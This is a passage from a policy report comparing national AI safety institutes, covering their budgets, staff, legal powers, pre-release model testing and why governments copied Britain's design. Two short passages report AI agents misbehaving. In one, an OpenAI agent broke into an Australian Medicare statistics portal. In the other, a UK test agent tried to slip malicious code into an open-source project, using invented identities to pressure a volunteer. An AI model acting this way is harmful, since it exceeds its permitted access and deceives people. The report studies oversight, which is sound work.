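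The legal form could matter more, because it affects pay. Pralle and colleagues suggest a limited company wholly owned by the federal government, like SPRIND, Germany's agency for disruptive innovation. A 2023 law lets SPRIND decide for itself to pay above federal rates when it has compelling reasons, and use 30% of its yearly federal funding flexibly across financial years. Parliament would have to grant these freedoms to a new institute separately, because they don't come with the company form. They would be the nearest German equivalent to the exemptions that helped the UK institute hire.

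In late October, the German government still had no concrete long-term plans for the institute's organisation, staff or funding and intended to build it up step by step, according to the Bundestag's *Schrittweiser Ausbau des KI-Sicherheitsinstituts AISI* (2026). The proposals of €60 million and more come from outside the government and are not the institute's budget.

### Australia opens an institute late

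A country could take part in the Network's shared research without an institute of its own. Australia was a founding member in 2024, about a year and a half before it announced an institute. Australian researchers contributed to the Network's joint tests of how models work in different languages and whether AI agents leak data or help with fraud.

Ayres and Charlton announced in *Establishment of Australian AI Safety Institute* that the institute would evaluate new AI capabilities, share information and support action against risks. The government committed A$29.9 million, or about £15 million. Even if spent in one year, that would be less than a quarter of the UK institute's annual budget.

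The institute belongs to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources. Kate Conroy leads it, and Paul Salmon, a safety scientist, was due to start as a research lead in July 2026. In his speech *AI Safety Forum* that month, Charlton said the team also included people who had worked at the UK institute and Google DeepMind. He gave no headcount, so it is hard to judge how much testing the team can do alone.

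Charlton said Australia's AI Safety Institute was testing frontier models with technical partners in its first month. The institute says those partners include the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's signals intelligence agency, and CSIRO, the national science agency. It also says it works with frontier developers under memorandums of understanding. None of this shows that it tests models before release. Agreements with the British and Canadian institutes in May gave it access to shared testing methods, which should save a late starter some work.

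Two research projects were under way by July. In the first, the Australian institute is working with the Gradient Institute, a research organisation, to study what can go wrong when many AI agents interact. For instance, one agent might pass on a false statement or a malicious instruction and others might act on it, even though each worked as its owner intended. The second project, led by CSIRO with British support, is about how people can supervise and check very capable systems. Both subjects are useful to a country that buys its models from abroad, because its businesses will be running the agents.

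The legal scholar Weatherall welcomed the government's attention to AI's risks in *Australia's government has woken up to the risks of AI* (2026) but called for more ambition. Australia's original plan left existing regulators responsible for harms in their own areas and had the institute give them technical advice. In July Charlton defended this as a faster way to apply rules, since those regulators already knew their sectors.

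By then an OpenAI agent had broken into an Australian government website. On 18 June it took information from a portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. OpenAI did not tell the government until September. The Associated Press' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI apologised for the breach and its slow response. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the direct effects minor but the incident unacceptable.

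On 10 November he announced a dedicated regulator for frontier AI companies operating in Australia. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the regulator would be able to penalise companies that refused independent checks of their models or failed to report cybersecurity incidents quickly. The institute would carry out the checks. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Office of AI*, created in July, is coordinating work on the legal standards.

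If parliament passes such a law, the Australian institute will have a regulator that can punish a company for keeping testers out, which the UK institute lacks. The institute will also need many more testers. The head of the Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where those people were in the plan the government announced.

### What waiting cost and what it saved

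The clearest case of exclusion came in April 2026, when Anthropic gave its Mythos model to 12 American technology companies and about 40 other organisations. Politico spoke to officials from eight European national cybersecurity agencies, and only Germany's BSI confirmed that it was in talks with Anthropic, though it had not tested the model. Some of the agencies had apparently had a limited preview, according to Gizmodo's *European Cyber Agencies Feel Left Out of Anthropic's Spooky AI Party*. The UK institute, by contrast, had tested Mythos, and the British government said it had already acted on the results. ActuIA's *Claude Mythos* reports that the Bank of England, the US Federal Reserve and the US Treasury had also received briefings.

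Germany had no institute and did not receive Mythos for testing, but neither did France, Japan, Canada, Singapore or South Korea, which all had one. The Decoder blames Europe's lack of an institute with technical skill comparable to that of Britain's. CEPA's *Europe Should Blame Itself for Its Mythos Exclusion* adds that Washington no longer fully trusts its European allies. Canada's exclusion suggests that trust is not the whole explanation, since Canada belongs to the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. A small German institute founded in 2024 would probably have made little difference. One the size of Britain's might have, but no other country had built one that large.

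Some were excluded for longer than others. In June Anthropic extended access to another 150 organisations in fifteen countries, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* reports that the EU also negotiated access to Mythos 5 for ENISA early that month, but that US export restrictions soon cut off foreign users. The Commission first confirmed in September, five months after the British results on the first version, that ENISA was testing the model.

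Countries that waited could read the published British results on Mythos free of charge, but a German bank could not learn from them which of its own systems were at risk. Pralle and colleagues write that until Germany builds its own capacity, it depends substantially on what foreign institutes choose to share.

An institute does not guarantee early warning of accidents. Australia's was open by July 2026, but the government did not hear about a June breach until September. A legal duty to report incidents would have helped more in that case than a larger testing team.

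Germany saved about €120 million by going two years without a British-sized institute, which would have cost €60 million a year. It also avoided the risks of testing. In the UK institute's July accident, an agent tried to put malicious code into a real open-source project and invented identities to pressure a volunteer into accepting it. The institute had deliberately given its agents internet access and had not been actively watching them. A new team with less experience could easily make the same mistake.

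Waiting still looks defensible for Ireland and New Zealand, because a team they could afford would probably not have obtained Mythos. It is harder to defend for Germany, which has the money and a large financial system to protect. Catching up also takes time. Britain, with the prime minister's support and an initial £100 million, needed about a year and a half from appointing Hogarth to publishing its first tests of unreleased models. With no settled budget or legal form in October 2026, Germany is unlikely to publish such tests before 2028.

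## Why governments copied the institute: learning, pressure and imitation

Japan opened its institute three months after the Bletchley Park summit. Germany took more than two years to act on the statement it had endorsed at Seoul, and decided to found an institute only after Mythos appeared. A government may copy an institution because it has seen it work, because other governments expect it to, or because it faces a new problem and has no better idea. The motive is likely to affect what the government builds. One that wants better tests will look for testers, while one that wants a seat at international meetings may be satisfied with an office that has none.

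### What the theories predict

In papers from 1996 and 2000, the political scientists David Dolowitz and David Marsh asked who transfers policies, what they transfer and why. Those involved include ministers, officials, pressure groups, think tanks, companies and consultants. They may borrow a goal, an institution, a technique or just a warning about what to avoid. Transfer ranges from outright copying, through adapting the ideas behind a policy or combining several models, to inspiration, where a foreign example prompts a quite different change.

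Dolowitz and Marsh also explained why transfers fail. A transfer is uninformed if the borrower knows too little about how the original works. It is incomplete if the borrower leaves out something that made the original succeed, and inappropriate if the borrower ignores important differences between the two countries.

The sociologists DiMaggio and Powell (1983) asked in *The Iron Cage Revisited* why organisations in the same field become so alike, a process they called institutional isomorphism. They identified three mechanisms. Coercive isomorphism comes from political pressure and the need for legitimacy. Mimetic isomorphism occurs when an organisation that doesn't know what works copies one that seems successful. Normative isomorphism occurs when people with similar professional training and careers bring the same ideas to each new employer.

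Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, had already distinguished an organisation's formal structure (its offices, posts, programmes and stated goals) from what its staff do all day. They argued that organisations gain legitimacy by adopting structures that society regards as proper, whether or not those structures improve the work. For example, once research and development became a recognised profession, organisations came under pressure to have a unit for it. If the proper structure gets in the way of the work, an organisation can keep the two apart and avoid close inspection.

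*Looking Like a State* (Pritchett, Woolcock and Andrews, 2012) applied this idea to developing countries. It uses "isomorphic mimicry" to mean copying the outward form of a capable organisation to hide that one's own does not function. A 1996 survey of government schools in rural India, for instance, found 48% of teachers absent. The paper also warns of "premature load bearing", where a new organisation is given tasks far beyond its strength and breaks down under them.

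Some solutions, such as vaccines, are easy for other countries to copy. Solutions are harder to copy when the work depends on many people using their own judgement. An AI safety institute does both kinds of work. Another government can download test software, but it has to develop its own judgement to interpret strange results and earn the trust of developers.

| Motive | What we would expect to see |
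|---|---|
| Learning | Study visits, adaptation to local needs, adoption after good results |
| Pressure | Launches timed to summits, commitments or membership |
| Mimicry | A matching name with few staff and little testing |
| Professional norms | The same people, tools and methods in several institutes |

### Launch dates and summits

The early launches cluster around international meetings.

| Body | Launch | Summit or first Network meeting nearby |
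|---|---|---|
| US centre | November 2023 | Same week as Bletchley Park |
| EU AI Office | January 2024 | None |
| Japan's institute | February 2024 | None, but the order came a month after Bletchley Park |
| Singapore's institute | 22 May 2024 | During the Seoul summit |
| Canadian institute | November 2024 | Same month as the Network's first meeting |
| South Korea's institute | November 2024 | Same month as the Network's first meeting |
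| France's INESIA | 31 January 2025 | Days before the Paris summit |
| Australia's institute | November 2025 (announced) | None |
| Germany's institute | June 2026 (decided) | None, but two months after Mythos |

Four of the first seven launches fell in the same calendar month as one of these meetings, and France's launch missed by a day. If the seven dates had been random over the 16 months from November 2023, the chance of four or more matches would have been about 7%, so coincidence is possible but unlikely.

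However, a summit may affect when a government announces an institute more than whether it decides to create one, because ministers like to arrive with something to announce. INESIA's members had worked together for more than a year before France gave them a common name, and Canada had announced its funding seven months before its institute opened.

Commitments were weaker than the dates suggest. Germany and Italy both endorsed the Seoul statement, but Germany delayed for a long time and Italy still has no institute. Countries could also join the Network without having an institute. CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) lists Australia and Kenya among the initial members, though neither was among the seven jurisdictions that Araujo and colleagues had counted a month earlier.

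Campaigners can use a government's international promises to put pressure on it at home. In April 2025, The Strategist's *As tensions grow, an Australian AI safety institute is a no-brainer* (2025) argued that Australia was the only signatory that had not kept its Seoul commitment. This claim was wrong, given the position of Germany and Italy, but it was an effective way to embarrass a government. The article also said an institute would give Australia "a seat at the table" and make it less dependent on other countries' expertise. When the government announced its institute that November, the campaign group Australians for AI Safety (2025) presented the decision as a response to calls dating back to 2023.

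The same article also finds the model attractive because an institute without legal powers is unlikely to annoy anyone. An industry association whose members include Google and Meta had just complained to President Trump about Australia's plans to regulate high-risk AI. The Strategist recommended an institute as a way to protect Australian interests without that political risk. Kore and Dhawan's *The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes* reports that some critics think governments may use institutes to delay or replace stricter rules.

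Competition between governments also created a kind of pressure, though no government was forcing another to act. The Centre for Future Generations' *The AI Safety Institute Network* attributes the rapid spread of institutes partly to each country's wish to shape international AI governance according to its own vision.

### What the early copiers could have learned

By May 2024, when the UK institute announced its first technical results, the United States, Japan, the EU, Canada and Singapore had all announced or opened their own bodies. The UK institute did not publish its first tests of unreleased models until late that year. Officials elsewhere may have heard more in private, but they had no public record of successful testing to base their decisions on. They were copying a promising design from a country that had acted quickly, which is close to what DiMaggio and Powell call mimetic isomorphism.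 In Dolowitz and Marsh's terms, the early transfers were at least partly uninformed, because even the British did not yet know which parts of their institute would work.

Britain popularised the idea of a national AI safety institute, but several countries combined it with a design of their own. *The OECD.AI Policy Navigator* is therefore too simple in describing the UK institute as the model for those in the United States, Japan, Canada, France, South Korea and Singapore. The US government announced its institute in the same month as Britain, Singapore's centre dates from 2022, and France deliberately created no new organisation.

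The later decisions look more like learning. In April 2026 the British technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said that many countries wanted to learn from the institute after its evaluation of Mythos (ARY News, *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says*). She was promoting her own institute, but other governments' actions support her claim. Germany named the British institute as its model in June. The New York Times reported in May that even the Trump administration was considering rules, similar in some ways to the British approach, for vetting AI models.

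Japan is the clearest example of how a government can copy first and learn afterwards. Its institute opened soon after a summit. More than two years later, the Cabinet Office based its 2026 plan on a comparison of several countries' institutes. Dolowitz and Marsh would call the resulting mixture a combination.

Other countries adapted the idea without such a public review. Singapore concentrated on languages, Canada concentrated on research grants, and South Korea wrote its institute into law. These choices could reflect sensible learning, or each government could have used what it already had. The two explanations are hard to tell apart because using an existing university centre is both a good adaptation and the easiest option.

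### How Britain encouraged the copying

Britain wanted other governments to follow it. When it announced in May 2024 that its institute would open an office in San Francisco, the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, said this would let other countries "tap into our expertise", according to City AM's *UK’s AI Safety Institute set to open in San Francisco*. She also hoped to set new international standards. A country has more influence over those standards when others adopt its methods, so Britain also stood to gain from sharing its expertise.

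Australia is the best-documented case. In 2025 Jade Leung, then the UK institute's chief technology officer, travelled there to meet government leaders. Olivia Shen of the United States Studies Centre, a think tank at the University of Sydney, helped organise the visit and told The New York Times that the institute had become a template for others. Leung also spoke at the centre's meeting of 60 experts in Sydney on 7 May, probably on the same trip. The centre's *Aligning security and economic interests in the age of AI* records that Microsoft and the Australian industry department supported the event, and that the department's most senior official took part.

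The Australian government announced its institute about six months later, and the industry department now runs it. The timing fits learning but is weak evidence that Leung changed anyone's mind. In March, before the meeting, Australian experts had already published an open letter asking for an institute, and the event's rules barred participants from revealing who had said what. Her visit may have shaped the institute more than it influenced the decision to create it.

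British help became more formal in May 2026, when the two institutes signed their agreement. According to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026), the Australian institute was still "being established". The department expected foreign expertise to help it build technical ability. The two sides agreed to share research and testing methods, and the UK government's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks* says staff exchanges could follow. Kendall promised that Britain would publish its best practice for evaluating models at a meeting of the institutes in July.

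This kind of help can prevent uninformed transfer, since the borrowing government can ask the people who built the original institute. It helps less with incomplete transfer, because British officials can explain how they hire outside the normal rules but can't change another government's rules.

### The same people and methods

There is clear evidence that professional norms have had an influence. Former UK institute staff work in the Australian team, and people have moved in both directions between the UK institute and the EU AI Office. Other institutes can use Britain's evaluation software, Inspect. The Network's joint tests also require members to agree on methods.

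Some of these links don't involve Britain. In March 2026, two months before the British agreement, Australia signed a memorandum on AI safety with Canada, published by the Department of Industry, Science and Resources. If professional norms are at work, we would expect methods to spread this way, among colleagues rather than from Britain's institute to its copies.

Normative isomorphism helps explain why institutes that started out quite different may grow more alike. It explains little about why governments founded them, since most of the shared work began afterward. But if every team learns from the same few people and uses the same software, they could all miss the same weakness in the tests.

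### Shared language and the move to "security"

Similar mission statements are weaker evidence of copying from Britain than they seem. Under the Seoul agreement, countries create institutes "to promote the safe, secure and trustworthy development of AI", but the Centre for Future Generations notes that each country interprets this phrase for itself. The Australian–Canadian memorandum uses the similar phrase "safe and trustworthy AI". The UK government was more specific in 2023, promising to develop the "sociotechnical infrastructure" needed to understand the risks of advanced AI and govern it. The common wording seems to come from summit declarations, which diplomats negotiate so that every government can sign them.

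The change from "safety" to "security" is a better test because we know when Britain made it, in February 2025. If other governments were simply imitating Britain, they should have renamed their institutes too. The Strategist suggested two months later that Australia use "security", but Australia chose "Safety". Japan, Canada, Singapore and South Korea have also kept "safety" in their institutes' names.

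Elsewhere the pattern is mixed. INESIA had "sécurité" in its name before Britain renamed its institute, and the German "Sicherheit" means both safety and security. Axios found that an early plan for renaming the US centre kept "Safety". The government then dropped the word without replacing it with "Security", though a bill in the House would add "Security" to the name. The Network's new name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, contains neither word.

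The word "security" has spread most clearly to agreements with Britain. Australia's memorandum with Canada is about AI "safety", while its memorandum with Britain is about "safety and security". Canada's renewed partnership with Britain is about AI "security". Governments seem willing to use their partner's vocabulary in a joint document without renaming their own institutes.

Britain may also have been responding to pressure. Kore and Dhawan link the institute's new name to a harder American attitude, which Vice President JD Vance had expressed at the Paris summit days earlier. They report that the institute changed "societal impacts" to "societal resilience" on its website and removed references to AI creating "unequal outcomes". The timing suggests a connection, but ministers also had their own reasons, including a wish to emphasise crime and national security.

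### Were the small institutes a façade?

If governments were imitating Britain, we would expect their institutes to have matching names but little capacity, and several fit that description. After two years, Japan's institute could not run its own model evaluations. Australia's received A$30 million over four years, which the Australian MP Kate Chaney criticises as far too little for the task in *Supercharging our AI Safety Institute now could make all the difference* (2026).

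But a small institute is not necessarily a case of isomorphic mimicry, which also requires the outward form to hide the lack of function. Japan's government instead published a harsh account of its institute's weaknesses and raised the budget. An organisation that survives on appearances would avoid that kind of inspection. Canada and Singapore have also been fairly open about what they do. Singapore's government told parliament that it had no access to Mythos.

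Pritchett and colleagues' theory should also be applied with care here, because their evidence comes from states that struggle to provide basic services. Japan, Canada and Australia have capable civil services that are short of one rare skill, and they can hire or train more people who have it if they decide to. An institute that takes a different form from Britain's has not necessarily failed, either. Pritchett and colleagues point out that the Netherlands gets good school results from a decentralised system quite unlike most of its neighbours'. Similarly, South Korea's laboratory or Singapore's university centre could in principle test models as well as a unit in a British ministry.

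A more immediate danger, especially in Australia, is "premature load bearing", or giving an institution work before it can do it. In November 2026 the government announced that its institute would carry out checks for a new regulator, only months after the institute had started testing. If the checks start before the institute has the testers to do them, it will have to approve work it can't properly examine or delay the companies it is supposed to check, and either would damage its reputation early.

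### India, Kenya and China

India was not among the Network's initial members, so membership cannot explain why it wanted an institute. In October 2024, Iyer reported in *From Safety to Innovation* that the government was consulting the public about one. Iyer expected developing countries to give more weight to innovation and the benefits of AI than the first institutes had. That would be adapting the model, as Brazil has since done by announcing an institute for environmental applications, according to Kore and Dhawan. India has now founded its institute too, but that is little evidence of how much testing it does.

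Kenya joined the Network in 2024, before it had an institute, and appeared on a list of countries with one by September 2026. Membership may have given Kenya access to other members' methods and a reason to create a body that could attend the meetings. It also helped the Network, which had no other African member. Kore and Dhawan pass on a warning that institutes in poorer countries could become token members if they lack money and technical staff. In that case the Network would be more international, but Kenya would gain little ability to test models.

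Iyer reports that China had an AI safety network under way by October 2024. According to The Strategist, by April 2025 China had created an AI safety institute and signalled that it wanted to work with the Western group, which it had not joined. Outside recognition, the kind of legitimacy Meyer and Rowan describe, is a plausible motive. Foreign institutes look for a counterpart with a familiar name and purpose, and inviting one body to a meeting is easier than choosing among many Chinese laboratories and ministries.

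China has practical reasons too. Unlike Kenya or Australia, it has several leading developers, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, and a government that wants to control what their products do. It would need some way to test models even if no foreigner recognised its institute. If the institute regularly evaluated Chinese models and let foreign researchers check the results, that would be evidence that its purpose was not only diplomatic. The Strategist is not an ideal source on this point, since it mentioned China to persuade Australia to act.

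### The same problem at the same time

Several governments may have created similar institutes because they faced the same problem. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and within a year ministers in many countries were dealing with the same few companies and hearing the same warnings. Most of them lacked officials who could test the companies' claims. A small technical unit is an obvious response, and the United States and Britain announced theirs at almost the same time.

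A common problem explains the need for a technical body better than it explains the name, since governments working independently would hardly all have chosen "AI Safety Institute". Italy, Spain and the Netherlands had the same problem and founded no institute. But many governments faced the same danger from Mythos in April 2026, and Germany might have decided to build its own testing team that summer even if the British one had not existed.

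There are only about a dozen cases, and they are not independent, since the same officials met at the same summits. A single government can also have several motives. An Australian minister could have made one announcement to keep a promise, answer campaigners, please an ally and find out what frontier models can do. Aydin notes in *Understanding how policymakers respond to problems by learning from abroad* that it is often hard to tell whether a government adopted a foreign model because of outside pressure, automatic imitation or real learning. Similarity between institutes does not settle the question either, because isomorphism, the process of organisations becoming alike, is a possible result of ideas spreading and not the cause, as Boxenbaum explains in *Isomorphism, Diffusion and Decoupling*.

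Cabinet papers from the months before each decision would be better evidence of why governments copied the institute than the new institutes' launch dates or names. They could show whether officials had compared several designs, asked British staff what had gone wrong, or mainly needed something for a minister to announce.

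## Did the later institutes reach comparable capacity?

None of the nine later bodies matches the UK institute on all three of money, technical staff and access to unreleased models. But the EU AI Office has far stronger legal powers, US agencies can ask to see American models before Britain does, and Japan's latest budget comes fairly close to Britain's for one year.

| Body | Annual budget | Technical staff | Known tests of unreleased frontier models | Legal basis | Power to compel |
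|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | £66m (2026) | Over 100 (2026) | Yes, since 2024 | Executive decision (2023) | None |
| United States | Up to $10m, about £7.5m (fiscal 2026) | Unknown; 12 to 30 staff in all (2024) | Yes, since 2024 | Executive decision (2023) | None |
| Japan | ¥380m, about £1.9m (fiscal 2024); one-off ¥8.8bn, about £44m (fiscal 2025) | Unknown; 31 staff in all (2026) | None known | Government decision (2023) | None |
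| South Korea | Unknown | Unknown | None known | AI framework law (2026) | None known |
| Singapore | At most S$10m, about £6m (2022–27) | Unknown | None known | Government designation (2024) | None |
| Canada | C$10m, about £5m (2024–29) | Unknown | None known | Government decision (2024) | None |
| France | Unknown | Unknown | None known | Government decision (2025); no legal personality | None |
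| EU | Unknown; €46.5m for set-up (2024) | At most 36 in the evaluation unit (2026) | One, through ENISA (2026) | Commission decision (2024) and AI Act | Yes, since August 2026 |
| Australia | A$7.5m, about £4m (from 2025) | Unknown | None known | Government decision (2025) | None; regulator announced (2026) |
| Germany | Not settled (2026) | Unknown | None known | Government decision (2026) | None |

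"None known" means that no such test has become public. A government may have run one in secret.

### Making the budgets comparable

Published budgets cover one to five years, so annual averages compare them more fairly than totals. Canada's C$50 million over five years averages C$10 million a year, and Australia's A$29.9 million over four years averages about A$7.5 million. These averages are a simplification, because a new institute usually spends less at first.

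The EU's €46.5 million was for set-up, not running costs, so it can't be used as an annual figure. Averaging Japan's one-off 8.8 billion yen with the previous year's 380 million yen gives about £23 million a year, roughly a third of the British budget.

Araujo and colleagues list $37 million in set-up funding for Singapore from 2022. This is almost certainly the S$50 million grant converted into US dollars, so adding the two figures would count the money twice.

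Separating grants from in-house work makes the biggest difference for Canada. Without CIFAR's C$27 million for outside researchers, Canada has about C$4.6 million (£2.5 million) a year. The UK institute gives grants too, but even if it had paid for the whole £27 million Alignment Project from one year's budget, it would have had £39 million left, more than 15 times the Canadian amount. With grants included on both sides, the UK budget is only about 12 times as large.

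The last step is to convert all the figures at one date. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* put £120 million at $161 million on 25 October 2026, or about $1.34 to the pound. The US figure in the table uses that rate, and the other conversions are approximate.

The UK institute has priority use of national supercomputers, and the US centre borrows experts from other agencies, so both can do more than their budgets alone would allow.

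### Is the British budget eight times the American one?

According to the Associated Press report published by ABC News, the US centre's $10 million is about one-eighth of the UK institute's annual budget. At the October exchange rate, the UK's £66 million is about $89 million, so the ratio is closer to nine to one. A ratio of eight would require a British budget of about £60 million, which is one year's share of the £240 million that the science ministry set aside over four years. The Associated Press may have used that figure, or it may have rounded. The American figure is a maximum, so the real gap could be wider.

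The British institute's budget is also likely to grow. In October 2026 the British government announced an additional £120 million for the institute, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026). If the government spreads this evenly over the three financial years from 2027–28, the annual budget would rise to about £106 million, or $142 million, which is 14 times the American figure. It would also exceed the $100 million a year that Jay Obernolte proposed for the US centre in June and then withdrew. The additional money alone is more than four times what Canada's institute received for five years.

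Other recent British figures are larger but cover more than the institute. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) mentions £500 million from the Budget for testing frontier AI, cyber defences, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils. The institute's new money is about a quarter of that sum. The same Budget gives £100 million to a new AI Biosecurity Lab, which will use AI to detect biological threats. OpenAI and Anthropic are supporting the lab with up to £200 million in credits for using their models, which helps the lab but does not pay anyone to test those models for the government.

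### Technical staff

The number of technical staff would be the best indicator of who can test a frontier model, but only Britain and the EU have published even roughly comparable figures. By headcount alone, the EU's evaluation unit of 36 is about where Britain's AI Security Institute was in May 2024, when it had more than 30 technical researchers.

Even the total number of staff at the US centre is uncertain. Araujo and colleagues counted around a dozen in October 2024, while the Japanese Cabinet Office's comparison lists about 30 for the same year. The difference could come from growth during the year or from counting people on loan.

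The centre may since have lost some of its most experienced people. In October 2026 the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited the news website The Information. They would report to the president's science adviser and the National Cyber Director, whom the commerce secretary had invited six months earlier to help manage the centre. The move would take a tenth of the centre's team of 30, though the three might continue the same work from the White House, which a headcount would not show.

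Japan's technical team is probably much smaller than its total staff of 31, since the institute could not evaluate models itself. Canada, Singapore, South Korea, France, Australia and Germany have no published figure for technical staff that we could compare with Britain's. France lacks one partly because it relies on four existing agencies.

In June 2026 the AI Security Institute released parts of the software behind its evaluations, in addition to Inspect. A small team at another institute can now run some British tests without building them, though it still needs people who notice when a result looks wrong.

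### Who tests models before release

Being allowed to test developers' unreleased models is a better sign of what an institute can do than its budget or headcount, which measure its resources. Developers have their own reasons to judge an institute's competence and security before they let it test those models.

System cards, the documents in which developers describe a new model and how they and others tested it, would be a good source for comparing the institutes' capacity. A count of the government bodies named in the 2025 and 2026 cards of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind would not depend on what the institutes publish about themselves. But companies choose which testers to mention, and some tests are secret, so even a complete count would give only the minimum number of government bodies that tested these companies' models.

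The smaller tally below covers models tested before they went on general sale. It is based on what institutes, officials and news organisations have made public since late 2024, and is not a count of system cards.

| Model | Year of test | Government testers named |
|---|---|---|
| Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2024 | UK institute, US centre |
| o1 | 2024 | UK institute, US centre |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.5 | 2025 | UK institute |
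| Claude Mythos Preview | 2026 | UK institute; US centre, reportedly |
| Mythos 5 | 2026 | UK institute, ENISA |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | UK institute |

The UK institute tested all six models, the US centre tested two and reportedly a third, and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, tested one. ENISA also received GPT-6 Astra, but the Commission did not say whether it did so before the model's release. No other country in the comparison is listed as a tester.

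Britain leads the tally partly because its institute publishes more than the others, which makes its tests easier to find. The tally covers only six models and none from Google, although the AI minister named Gemini 4 Argon when he said that Britain would keep its early access.

The American count is the most likely to be too low, because the US centre has stopped publishing its research and the government's cyber tests are classified. If US agencies examine every new frontier model first, as a senior official said in September 2026, the US government as a whole has better access than Britain, even though its centre is much smaller.

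The lack of known tests by the other countries is fairly convincing evidence that they didn't run any, because none of them received Mythos for safety testing in April 2026 and Singapore has said publicly that it had no access.

The United States has access at least equal to Britain's, the EU has begun to gain it, and the other seven have no public record of such tests.

### Law and the power to compel

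The EU AI Office has the strongest legal footing, followed by South Korea's institute, which has its own statute. The UK institute and the US centre have done the most testing, but neither has its own statute or any power to compel companies.

*Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by British MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, calls the institute's work "invaluable" but lists its lack of statutory powers over model access among ten gaps in Britain's arrangements. The committee points out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that companies will give early access, disclose incidents, or act when their own safety assessments differ from the government's.

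The Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, argues in *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* that the UK institute should not become a regulator, because this would threaten its status as a trusted, independent technical body. If that is right, an empty entry under "power to compel" need not count against an institute. Another public body could still hold that power, as Australia plans.

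It therefore makes sense to judge the legal position of the whole jurisdiction as well as the institute's. France and Germany look stronger on that basis because the EU AI Office can act against a developer that sells in their markets, although neither country's institute can order the Office to act. Britain looks no stronger, since at the end of November 2026 the prime minister was still asking companies to be transparent and offering them the institute's help with independent evaluation.

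### Is it fair to judge the others by Britain?

Comparing the institutes on frontier testing favours Britain's, which was designed for it. Araujo and colleagues record the criticism that the first institutes specialised too narrowly and neglected fairness and bias, or innovation and national competitiveness. By those standards, Britain would not obviously come first. Singapore has led work on how safeguards perform in different languages, and Canada funds projects on faked evidence in court and bias against dialects. A hospital in Osaka may find a Japanese guide more useful than the British report on Mythos.

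Spending per person is a fair measure of a country's commitment, though a poor one of its institute's capacity. The British budget is a little under £1 per person. Singapore's grant comes to nearly as much, at most about 90p, if we count the whole grant, including the part that has nothing to do with AI safety. Canada and Australia spend about 13p or 14p and the United States about 2p.

The objection is weaker where a government itself chose frontier testing as a goal, as Japan and Germany did when they took the UK institute as their benchmark. Australia, the EU and the United States have also given their bodies the job of evaluating advanced models. These five can fairly be compared with Britain on testing, and they are well behind, except that American access may be better than Britain's.

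The case for a different standard is stronger for Canada, Singapore, France and South Korea. If we judged the institutes on multilingual testing, Singapore would move from the lower half of the comparison to near the top. Canada would also rise if we judged it by the range of research it supports with little money. Neither would be closer to Britain on frontier testing. Singapore has been trying to get access to frontier models since at least June 2026, so it does not seem content to leave that work to others. France and South Korea are harder to place by any standard because we don't know what their institutes spend or how many people they have to run tests.

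## Which conditions made the British model work

The UK institute has the largest known team testing frontier models and the longest public record of testing them before release. To explain this by a condition such as London's supply of researchers, we have to show that Britain had the condition, that it helped build the institute's capacity, and that other institutes are weaker partly because they lack it.

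Other countries can show where an explanation of Britain's success fails. A condition was not sufficient if a country had it and still built a weak institute, and it was not necessary if a country lacked it but tests unreleased models anyway. Apart from Britain, only the United States and the EU are publicly known to test unreleased models, so there is little evidence for calling any condition necessary.

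### London's researchers

Britain has only about 9% more AI researchers than Canada, according to Stanford HAI's *2026 AI Index report* (2026), which counts people whose papers, datasets or models show that they work on AI.

| Country | AI researchers, 2025 | Per 100,000 people | Share with a PhD |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 220,520 | 65 | 42% |
| Germany | 48,520 | 58 | 26% |
| Britain | 34,370 | 50 | 51% |
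| Canada | 31,450 | 76 | 37% |
| France | 18,820 | 27 | 41% |
| Singapore | 6,610 | 110 | 36% |

The gap is wider among people with doctorates, of whom Britain has about 17,600 and Canada about 11,500. Canada's share of the very best researchers is disputed. The OECD ranked it second in the world in 2024, with 10% of the top tier, according to the C.D. Howe Institute (2025). But Hemmadi (2024), in *Canada may be losing ground in AI research race, analysis suggests*, reports that its share of the most elite researchers fell from 10% in 2019 to 3% in 2022. Those figures come from the think tank MacroPolo, which counted authors of papers that one leading conference chose for oral presentation. MacroPolo also estimated that more of the top researchers with Canadian graduate training worked in the United States than in Canada.

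Even so, a shortage of researchers can't explain why Canada has no comparable testing team, because such a team needs few people. A hundred technical staff would be about 0.3% of the researchers in either country. In Germany, which has more researchers than Britain but didn't found an institute until 2026, the same number would be 0.2%.

Japan and South Korea have fewer researchers to recruit, about 6,000 each. But Interface's *Technical Tiers* (2025) found that specialists in deep learning, the technique behind frontier models, made up 20% of Japan's AI workforce and 27% of South Korea's. These shares were among the highest in the 31 countries it studied.

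London's concentration of talent may matter more than the national total. Sequoia's *A talented home for AI* lists about 20,000 engineers in London and 195,000 AI engineers in Europe. If both figures count the same kind of engineer, about one in ten works in London. City AM's *London claims number two spot in global ranking of AI hubs* reports that the property firm Colliers ranks the city second to San Francisco for tech talent.

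London has both AI researchers and government ministries, so a researcher can spend two years in government and go back to industry without moving house. Canada's ministries are in Ottawa, away from its three national AI institutes. Paris also has both researchers and ministries, but France did not build a testing team there.

Skilled researchers were necessary to design the tests, but several other countries had enough of them. Britain also hired from abroad. Xander Davies, the American who leads the red team, came to London after Harvard instead of taking a job in San Francisco, according to The New York Times.

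### Developers next door

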